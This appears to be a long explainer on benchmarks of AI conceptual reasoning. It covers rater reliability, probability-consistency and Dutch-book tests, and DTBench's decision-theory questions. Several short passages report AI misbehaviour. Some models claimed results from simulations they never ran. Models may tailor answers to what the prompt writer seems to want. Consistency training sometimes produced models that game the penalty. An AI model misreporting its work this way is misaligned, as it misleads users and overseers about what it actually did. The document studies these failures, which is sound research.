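Reliability here means the expected correlation between one group's average mark and the average from another group of the same size. If the correlation between two people's marks were a hypothetical 0.6, averaging two people's marks would give a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, and averaging four would give 2.4/2.8 = 0.86. Each additional marker raises reliability by less than the one before.

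According to DSDEN 74, a local education authority in France, Laugier and Weinberg found that it would take 13 markers in mathematics and 127 in philosophy to get an average that one more mark would hardly change. Those examiners were marking whole exam scripts without LMCA's detailed rubric, so a single critique should need far fewer markers, though probably more than one.

Cooper and colleagues' main reply is that the other raters' results support Cooper's ratings. In 2025 they also planned to collect second ratings for more critiques and to have more ratings double-checked. The total number of ratings beyond each critique's first rose from 507 to 679 by August 2026, but the number of critiques grew faster.

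### Similar raters

Averaging removes random mistakes but not those that all the raters share. Four of the six people in the test wrote the paper together, and the August 2026 announcement lists all four at Redwood Research. People who have worked together for years on the same philosophical questions may come to find the same arguments convincing. The four also wrote the instructions they followed, so they may understand them in a way that outsiders would not.

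*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets of rated arguments, includes a pilot study showing the importance of choosing annotators carefully. The survey favours datasets that keep each person's ratings, because an average can hide real differences between groups of people. LMCA keeps individual ratings, but it has so few raters that there are hardly any groups to compare.

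Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ with other raters. In their experience, differences in intuition caused far less disagreement than differences in interpretation, but one would also expect this from a group with similar intuitions. The freedom example shows that they don't agree on everything. A better test would be to give the same 52 critiques and the rubric to philosophers who have never worked with the team, preferably including some who reject its usual views on ethics and decision theory.

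### Conformity and shared mistakes

The ratings moved closer together after discussion. The raters may have corrected mistakes, or they may have given in to one another. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed, which should have reduced the pressure to conform, but people cannot always tell whether a colleague's argument or confidence persuaded them.

When Cooper double-checked her ratings, she moved much closer to the eventual group average before anyone had discussed the critiques with her, so at least part of the agreement came from rereading. However, her own views helped shape that average, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would against an independent standard. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* notes that the dataset records ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations, so other researchers can check how much the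 discussions changed the ratings. They could also have two separate groups discuss the same critiques and see whether the groups reach similar ratings.

Even independent agreement shows only that a measure is reliable. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* discusses this problem for expert evaluations of research papers, which also lack a true score to compare with. Two evaluators' scores will correlate if they reflect a paper's real quality, but they may also correlate because the evaluators share prejudices or misread the paper in the same way. The Unjournal still treats agreement as a reason to be more confident, which seems right, since ratings unconnected to quality would often disagree.

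Readers can check the experts' verdict on some LMCA critiques for themselves. For example, the Aunt Dahlia reply mistakes a report of a belief for a moral claim, a logical error that a reader can confirm in a minute. The case of the person born without legs can't be checked this way, so nobody can show whether Cooper's 0.35 or Oesterheld's 0.78 is closer to the truth.

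## Consistency of probabilities and preferences

Some tests don't need expert ratings because they compare a model's answers only with one another. Suppose a model puts the chance that insects are conscious at 20% and the chance that insects and crabs are both conscious at 30%. At least one of these answers must be wrong, which a reader can tell without knowing anything about insects.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for models whose decisions people can no longer check. Each consistency constraint pairs a relation between questions with a relation that the true answers must then satisfy. For example, a football team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least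 one of the two answers is wrong, but the constraint doesn't show which. A model that satisfies the constraint may still be wrong about both.

Consistency in this sense also differs from giving the same answer each time a question is repeated. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each question about stock returns five times. The model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions, but its answers to related questions still contradicted one another.

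### Dutch books

A model that bets using inconsistent probabilities can lose money. Suppose a bet on A pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of 0.3, its fair price for this bet should be 0.30, whether it is buying or selling.

Suppose a model assigns P(A) = 0.3 and P(A and B) = 0.4. An opponent buys a bet on A from the model for 0.30 and sells the model a bet on "A and B" for 0.40, where each bet pays 1 if it wins. The model has then lost 0.10, and it can't recover the loss because it must pay out on A whenever it collects on "A and B".

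| What happens | Prices paid and received | Bet on A | Bet on A and B | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.10 | −1 | +1 | −0.10 |
| A without B | −0.10 | −1 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Not A | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution is consistent with all of them.

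*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate language models without an answer key. A program looks for the most profitable set of bets against the model's answers and reports the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake. In the example, the opponent stakes 1 on each of two bets, so the profit is 0.10/2 = 0.05. This number also measures how far the model's answers are from being consistent. Changing both probabilities to 0.35, a move of 0.05 each, would remove the contradiction.

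This method finds every inconsistency in a set of answers, including some that can't be found by comparing answers two at a time. Suppose three candidates are standing for one post and a model gives each a 50% chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three add up to 150%. Someone who bet at these probabilities would pay 1.50 for three bets, each returning 1 if its candidate won, and would get back at most 1.

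### Types of constraint

Researchers can look for every possible Dutch book only if they know all the logical relations among the events. When they start from ordinary questions, they usually check a few relations at a time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten kinds of check to forecasts of real events. The last column of the table shows which checks a model would pass by answering 0.5 to every question.

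| Check | Rule | Does always answering 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | Yes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | Yes |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes |
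| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | No |
| Double conditional | P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) | No |

A model with no relevant knowledge can therefore pass seven of the ten checks by always answering 0.5. It fails the "but" check because A and "B and not A" exclude each other, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of "A or B", and 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A benchmark made up mostly of negation and paraphrase checks would give this model an excellent score.

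The choice of penalty matters too. Suppose one model gives A and "not A" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss the required total of 1 by 0.1, and both have a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit of stake. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine an opponent trading with a market maker that sets its prices by a logarithmic rule. For a negation check with answers p and q, the guaranteed profit is then

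−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The formula penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, which makes sense if the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%. The researchers counted a check as failed when the profit reached 0.01, so that small random variation in a model's answers would not count as a contradiction.

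### Inconsistent preferences

Preferences can contradict one another as well. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay one cent for each swap to something they like better. Starting with tea, they pay to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, and then the coffee for tea. After this cycle, which economists call a money pump, they have tea again and three cents less.

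Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, looked for such cycles in the choices of ten models, all now old, as they compared pairs of summaries, search results or events in a story. One measure was the share of five-item groups in which a model's choices contained no cycle. Five items form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of choices. Only 120 of these contain no cycle, one for each possible ranking of the items, so a model choosing at random would avoid cycles about 12% of the time.

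When comparing summaries, Mistral-7B avoided preference cycles in 95.1% of groups. But swapping the order of the two summaries in the prompt left its choice unchanged only 59.9% of the time, and it agreed with human judges on just 63.6% of pairs. A model evidently needs only a stable way of ranking things to avoid cycles, even if it ranks them badly.

On the summaries, all ten models produced more cycles when they wrote out step-by-step reasoning before choosing. For GPT-3.5, the share of groups without cycles fell from 82.5% to 63.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models applied slightly different standards each time they reasoned about a pair.

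Economists can also test preferences through spending decisions. In an invented example, a shopper has 12 coins to spend each day:

- On Monday an apple costs 1 coin and a pear costs 2. The shopper buys 2 apples and 5 pears.
- On Tuesday an apple costs 2 coins and a pear costs 1. The shopper buys 5 apples and 2 pears.

Tuesday's basket would have cost only 9 coins on Monday, so the shopper seems to prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost 9 coins on Tuesday, when the shopper chose Tuesday's basket. No stable preferences in which more fruit is better can explain both choices.

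The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's purchases fit some sensible set of preferences if and only if the purchases contain no contradiction of this kind. Andrews suggests giving models many such budgets and scoring their choices with an index that Afriat later devised. The shopper's index is 9/12 = 0.75, because the contradiction disappears if a basket counts as affordable only when it costs less than 75% of the budget. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, which was higher than people scored in comparable experiments. However, it chose between only two goods and faced relatively few budgets, so it had few opportunities to contradict itself.

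A model could pass both kinds of test and still not act on its own probabilities. It might rate rain as almost certain and then bet on sunshine at even odds. Andrews describes a test for this based on a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model divides a budget between securities that each pay out in one possible state of the world, and a program checks whether any single set of beliefs and attitudes to money could explain its choices. Nobody appears to have run this test on language models yet.

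### ACCoRD

ACCoRD applies consistency constraints to conceptual questions. Every constraint concerns either numerical probabilities or how a model ranks its preferences. Cooper and colleagues put related questions to separate instances of the same model, so the instance that estimates P(A and B) has no access to the other's estimate of P(A).

Models generated close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 of them themselves, about 4% of the total and an average of about 32 per type. Only these 567 count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

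People who disagree about a conceptual question often agree on which answers fit together, so they can approve a constraint without deciding, for example, whether insects are conscious. Oesterheld, in a post on LessWrong, gives this as a main reason for hoping that consistency can be a reliable measure. But the people approving a constraint still have to decide whether it holds, which can itself be a conceptual question. Anyone who thinks that pain is by definition a conscious experience will say that "insects feel pain" can't be more probable than "insects are conscious". Someone who uses "pain" for any internal signal of injury that changes an animal's behaviour could reasonably disagree.

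Negations can be just as awkward. A person who thinks that justice is an illusion will reject both "the death penalty is just" and "the death penalty is unjust". If a benchmark required the probabilities of these two statements to add up to 1, it would penalise a model for giving this view any weight. Questions about future events have fewer of these problems because their writers can specify exactly what counts as a "yes". Even so, Paleka and colleagues had a model check every set of questions and reject those in which, for example, the supposed negation was not a true negation.

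ACCoRD scores random guessing at 0 and perfect consistency at 100. The best models were still well below 100 in August 2026, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would approach it. Older consistency tests, which check whether models can keep statements from contradicting one another, have become too easy. The best models already exceed 95% accuracy on them, according to *LogiConBench*.

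### Contradictions in practice

Very capable systems can still give inconsistent evaluations. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Across 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but when the researchers played its recommended move for Black, the estimate fell to 0%.

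Such mistakes became rarer when the program searched further ahead, but only slowly. Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also found up to nine times as many failures by looking for them deliberately instead of picking positions at random. Serious contradictions may therefore be easy to find even when inconsistency is rare on ordinary questions.

The language models in the same paper did worse. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse from one year to the next, although a record can only improve. GPT-3.5 sometimes granted a suspect bail only after the researchers added a crime to the suspect's criminal history.

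Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Any combination of these ranges is an event, for example "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". Excluding the impossible and certain events leaves 14. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session and repeated the exercise for 100 combinations of stock and date.

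In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833. When asked for the probability that the return would fall in either range, it gave 0.8167. An opponent who staked a third of a unit on each of the three bets would be certain to make a profit of 0.011 units.

This was an unusually bad case for the model, which was the most consistent of the 15, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002. The least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, about a hundred times as much.

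GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less consistent when the researchers added irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", some of which raised the guaranteed profit roughly tenfold. But the contradictions almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one prompt.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, with questions about politics, the economy and other future events. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in the same chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

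The models apparently knew the rules of probability and could apply them when they saw the related questions together. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models lack a lasting set of beliefs shared across chats. ACCoRD is therefore a much harder test than one long conversation would be, because it puts related questions to separate instances. This also resembles ordinary use, in which different people ask a model related questions without seeing one another's chats.

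Training on text by many authors could cause some of these contradictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a simplified case in which half of the training texts come from an author who accepts a claim and half from one who rejects it. Each author writes in their own preferred style 80% of the time and in the other's 20% of the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% when a question is written in the accepting author's preferred style and 20% when it is written in the rejecting author's. An opponent could buy a bet on the claim from the model at 0.20 and sell it back at 0.80. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the texts perfectly.

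Conceptual questions seem especially prone to this problem, since people who write about them often disagree and schools of thought use different vocabulary. Dragonevskiy asked small Qwen models each question once in Russian and once in English, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.02 to 0.15. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

### Updating on evidence

A model's probabilities should also be consistent over time, which means changing according to Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. If two hypotheses start at 50% each and a test result is three times as probable under the first as under the second, their probabilities should move to 75% and 25%.

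Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. A model had to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to by choosing among six experiments, and it reported its probabilities after each result. The researchers gave it all the relevant starting probabilities, so a program could calculate the correct answer at every stage. Without extended reasoning, every model's final probability for the true class was on average at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent when it used extended reasoning.

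In a harder version, no formula gives the exact probabilities, so the natural method is to run a simulation. Models that could not run code recognised this, but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal agent.

### Whether consistent models reason better

Replacing an inconsistent set of probabilities with the nearest consistent set reduces the total squared error whatever happens. In the example with P(A) = 0.3 and P(A and B) = 0.4, the nearest consistent probabilities are both 0.35. If A doesn't happen, the total squared error falls from 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. If both A and B happen, it falls from 0.85 to 0.845, and if A happens without B, from 0.65 to 0.545.

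The guaranteed improvement is only 0.005, and it may not bring the model any closer to a sensible estimate. If careful experts would put P(A) at 0.9, a model that answers 0.35 to both questions is still badly wrong.

In forecasting, however, more consistent models tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would make them look both more accurate and more consistent. Paleka and colleagues asked only about events after their models' training data ended, and still found correlations above 0.9 between accuracy and consistency on some of their checks. The conditional check, which a model can't pass by always answering 0.5, was among the best predictors of accuracy, while other checks predicted it poorly.

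These comparisons are between different models, and a generally more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate. They therefore support using consistency to guess which forecaster is better, but they don't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

A medical study found the opposite relationship. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models by having them produce something to a specification and later judge whether it met that specification. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then tried to answer the new question. The study also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had identified in earlier model answers. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the study controlled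 for benchmark performance.

A model with a stable misconception could produce this result, since it would make the same mistake when writing an answer and when checking it. The study covered only ten models and one set of medical mistakes, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. It measured whether models agree with their own earlier work, which is different from whether their probabilities are consistent with one another.

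### An experiment with conceptual arguments

Oesterheld looked for the same relationship in conceptual reasoning, using LMCA. Models slightly reworded critiques from the dataset, and he approved 398 of the new versions by hand. A good judge should give both versions of a critique about the same rating. He compared each model's consistency on these pairs with its weighted ranking error on LMCA, which measures how well it orders critiques of the same position.

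Models' ratings vary from one attempt to the next, so Oesterheld measured consistency by collecting 20 to 40 ratings of each version and comparing the averages. Even if a model has no real preference between two versions, these averages will differ a little by chance. For example, if its ratings of each version have a standard deviation of 0.2 and there are 20 ratings of each, the squared difference between the averages will be (0.04 + 0.04)/20 = 0.004 on average. Oesterheld's formula subtracts an estimate of this amount.

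It then divides the result by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Otherwise, a model that gave every critique 0.3 would look perfectly consistent. He acknowledges that a model can still look more consistent by giving many ratings of 0 and 1, which increases its variance and may even make it easier to give two versions the same rating.

He ran the comparison in three ways:

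| What varied | Number compared | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| The prompt and temperature, with GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| The prompt and temperature, with Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

A positive correlation means that the more consistent judges were also better ones. (Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and the p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.)

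The comparison between models leaves out a Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation from 0.38 to 0.19, and even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between models. GPT-4.1 nano was one of the most consistent models, although it had done no better than random at ranking critiques in the 2025 tests. A commenter on Oesterheld's post also expected general capability to explain much of the relationship.

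The results for GPT-5 Nano avoid that objection because the model stays the same. Oesterheld also considers them more important because trying many prompts and keeping the most consistent one is a very crude form of training for consistency. For GPT-5 Nano, this would probably have selected slightly better judges. For Claude Haiku 3, there is no sign that it would have helped, and Anthropic retired the model before he could collect more data.

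Random error may have hidden a stronger correlation, because GPT-5 Nano's scores were so uncertain that the confidence intervals for nearly all the prompts overlapped. Rewording is also among the easiest constraints to satisfy without thinking. ACCoRD's wider range of constraints might correlate more closely with good judgement, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Rewarding consistency

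To help improve models, consistency must also remain a useful signal when developers optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The forecaster became more consistent on the kinds of check used for the adjustment but not on other kinds, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model on factual questions with an added penalty for every Dutch book. The typical violation of the negation rule fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the facts alone. But two of the four training runs achieved this with useless models, which either answered close to 0.5 whatever the question or gave confident answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Both models did no better than chance on simple chains of inference.

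Dragonevskiy largely solved the problem by adding a third element to the training, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the standard he had set in advance for a stable result. On average, the models were about as accurate on new facts as models trained without the Dutch book penalty (84.8% against 83.2%) and far more consistent. The same settings were less reliable on a larger model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four lost much of its factual accuracy.

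The larger model's results also show that a good consistency score can be misleading. Before any of this training, the model had almost no inconsistency within a single question format, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers. Consistency alone doesn't distinguish such a model from one that has thought carefully about each question.

Conceptual questions lack the known answers that kept Dragonevskiy's models informative. A developer could still train a model to be accurate about ordinary facts and consistent about philosophy at the same time. The model might then learn to think through its philosophical answers, or it might learn to assign a probability of 0.5 whenever a question looks philosophical.

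## Reasoning about decision theory

DTBench tests models on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between its options. Experts in this field disagree about choices that are evidence of something they don't cause, but the benchmark's questions have right answers. A model therefore can't do well by answering 0.5 to everything, a strategy that can pass many consistency checks on philosophical questions without any reasoning.

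### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a version with two boxes. A transparent box visibly contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly accurate predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The agent knows all this but not what the predictor guessed.

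*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that Nozick described two ways of reasoning about Newcomb's problem, both of which seem valid. The first compares expected payoffs. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while an agent that takes both can expect only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The second starts from the fact that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't. In either case, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

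Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by what is likely to happen given that the agent does it, so it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it causes. Taking the second box can't change a prediction already made, so CDT recommends taking both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most popular answer, at about 39%.

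### A dilemma between near-copies

The same conflict arises when an agent deals with a copy of itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is rare for people but common for AI agents, which often run on the same model. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points an agent gets against a near-copy.

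| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. For EDT, the agent's own choice is then strong evidence about the copy's:

- Cooperating is worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97.
- Defecting is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04.

EDT therefore recommends cooperating. CDT treats the probability q that the copy cooperates as fixed, because the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Defecting is worth more for every q, so CDT recommends it. Even if the agent were 99% sure that the copy would cooperate, CDT would value defecting at 4.96 and cooperating at 2.97.

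Defenders of EDT can point out that two copies following EDT will usually get 3 points each, while two following CDT will get 1 each. Defenders of CDT can reply that this compares two kinds of agent, and a particular agent can't choose which kind of copy it faces. Once the copy has made its choice, the agent gains at least one point by defecting.

EDT recommends cooperating only when the probability p that both players make the same choice is above 5/7, or about 71%, because cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has an expected payoff of 5 − 4p.

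### Agreed answers in a disputed field

People on both sides can accept every number in this example and still disagree about which calculation should guide the agent. Benchmark writers can therefore ask questions that have agreed answers, such as what CDT recommends here, instead of asking what the agent should do.

Such questions can be harder than they look. In an invented example, the opaque box in Newcomb's problem contains $1,001 instead of $1 million when the predictor expects one-boxing, and the predictor is still right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. EDT, like CDT, therefore recommends taking both boxes. A model that had only memorised "EDT takes one box" would get this wrong.

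In an informal test in early 2026, several leading models gave their own opinions about this variant. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both calculated that taking one box was worth about $990 and taking two was worth about $1,010. DeepSeek took both boxes, but Grok took only one, which neither theory recommends given those values.

DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published research on decision theory, wrote the vast majority. According to Cooper and colleagues, Emery Cooper independently validated the 407 capability questions, which have uncontroversial answers. The other 130 are attitude questions, which measure which theory a model favours and don't count towards its score. According to Epoch AI, they cover topics such as whether the model recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

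Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions because many of them have few options. For example, guessing would score 40% on a test where two fifths of the questions had two options and the rest had three.

Even what a theory recommends can be controversial. In a case called the Smoking Lesion, a genetic defect causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. CDT recommends smoking because smoking can't cause the cancer. Critics object that EDT foolishly recommends abstaining, since smoking is evidence of the defect. Many defenders of EDT deny that it recommends abstaining. They argue that the defect would lead people to smoke by making them want to, and the person has already noticed that desire, so smoking is no further evidence of the defect.

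DTBench's makers discuss this case in comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an online review of the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7. They included very few questions of this type and did not assume that EDT recommends abstaining. This keeps the answer key uncontroversial but leaves the case that critics of EDT most often cite thinly covered.

A different problem with attitude questions is that a model can choose an answer for reasons unrelated to decision theory. In an example that Cooper calls "confounded", Alice asks an AI assistant to check a program for training an AI agent. The assistant notices that the agent will come to act more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who favours EDT might also say no, for example because Alice never asked about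 the agent's decision theory.

### Scores on the capability questions

Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly by August 2026, or about 399 of 407. When Fable 5 refused a question in the index's tests, the researchers used an answer from Claude Opus 5, so a few of the 399 correct answers may have come from Opus 5. The benchmark's makers believe a perfect model would score 100% or very close to it.

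With 407 questions, a score of 98% has a margin of error of about ±1.4 points. The benchmark therefore can't reliably distinguish between two excellent models, which limits its value in a combined index. More reasoning effort doesn't raise recent models' scores much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a section on decision theory, but Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists none. Perhaps the company saw no reason to repeat the test because scores had so little room to improve.

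A score of 98% shows that a model can apply a stated theory to unfamiliar situations. The model has to keep track of what each agent knows, separate what an act causes from what it indicates, and do some arithmetic. Most of the questions are original, so a model can't rely only on remembering the classic problems, although models trained after the first version came out in 2024 may have seen some of the new ones.

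A high score on DTBench doesn't show that a model is good at conceptual reasoning in general. The questions specify which theory to use, so the model doesn't have to decide which assumptions are plausible or whether an objection matters. Similarly, someone can calculate taxes perfectly under two rival tax laws but have poor judgement about which is fairer. In August 2026, the best models were close to perfect on DTBench but still well below the estimated ceiling on LMCA, which requires them to judge arguments.

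### Why capable models favour EDT

In their 2024 paper on the first version of the questions, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues unexpectedly found that models that did better on the capability questions also gave more answers that favoured EDT. The same was true of models that did better on an exam covering many school and university subjects, and of models that ranked higher in people's votes between chatbots. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic later found the same correlation in its own tests.

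In August 2026 the benchmark's makers looked at newer models from several companies. The table shows how closely a model's preference against CDT's answers correlated with three other measures. TextArena is an outside measure of capability. The release-date figure for Anthropic covers only its flagship models.

| Developer | DTBench capability | TextArena | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
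| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The correlation with DTBench capability was 0.80 across all developers and 0.78 without Anthropic's models. The trend therefore holds among other developers' models too, although the correlation is much stronger among Anthropic's.

"Favouring EDT" describes the trend only loosely, because a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), agrees with EDT on nearly all of DTBench's questions, according to the benchmark's makers. FDT tells an agent to treat its choice as the output of a procedure that predictors and copies may also be running, and to choose the best output. Like EDT, it recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a copy. When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 attempts.

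EDT and FDT differ in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is good at reading people finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for payment on arrival, but will help only someone who is really going to pay. Once in town, the hitchhiker is already safe and gains nothing by paying. In its usual form, EDT recommends keeping the money, as CDT does. FDT recommends paying, because people who would keep the money never get the lift.

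*Opus 4.7 Part 1* presents the objection that the trend is actually towards FDT, and that DTBench can't detect this because its answers are labelled only for EDT and CDT. The replies under the review partly support this, since the test can't distinguish a correlation with EDT from one with FDT. But FDT doesn't explain most of the exceptions. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to agree fully with EDT on 17 unconfounded questions. On 13 of these, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing, so a model that consistently followed FDT would have given the EDT answer.

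The cause of the trend is unknown. Perhaps more capable models understand the arguments better, and the arguments against CDT are stronger. But philosophers who favour CDT also understand the arguments, so understanding them is evidently not enough to make someone reject CDT.

A more mundane possibility is that all models lean towards EDT equally, but weaker ones misunderstand more of the questions. Suppose every model gives the EDT answer to 80% of the two-option questions it understands and picks at random on the rest. A model that understands half the questions will then give the EDT answer 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of the time, while one that understands all of them will give it 80% of the time.

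The 2024 paper tested this explanation with groups of questions about the same scenario. In each group, some questions asked what EDT or CDT would recommend, and others asked what the model itself would do. If weaker models merely misunderstood more scenarios, a model's score on the first type should explain its answers to the second. But even after accounting for that score, a model's overall capability helped predict whether it would side with EDT. This is evidence against the mundane explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a few questions measure a model's understanding of a scenario only roughly, and its overall capability may provide some of the missing information.

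Training text could also matter. Writers on LessWrong often favour one-boxing, and some people there suspect that Anthropic trains its models on more of this material than it used to. The tight correlation with release dates fits this guess, but anything that changed steadily at Anthropic would produce it. Anthropic's flagship models also became more capable over time, so the correlation fits equally well with the idea that better understanding changes models' views. OpenAI's weaker correlation is a reason to doubt that capability alone determines models' attitudes.

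The attitude could then spread if other companies train their models on Claude's output. This would explain why the trend remains when Anthropic's models are excluded, but so far it is speculation.

The question writers' views may also have influenced the results. Several of them have argued that AI systems acting on CDT would be dangerous, partly because they would fail to cooperate with one another. People with this concern might think of more scenarios in which CDT does badly. That could raise the share of EDT answers for every model, but it doesn't by itself explain why the share grows with capability.

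More capable models may be better at guessing what the prompt's writer wants to hear. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the standard prompt, but took only one when told to ignore philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. Its first answer may have been partly a report of what philosophers think. Deferring to philosophers pushed the model towards CDT, so it can't explain the general trend towards EDT. But the test does show that an attitude score can depend on whose opinion a model takes the question to be about.

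### Training a model towards CDT

An experiment changed the attitude of Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, by rewarding it for its choices in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In the basic version, each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other copy lost 1.

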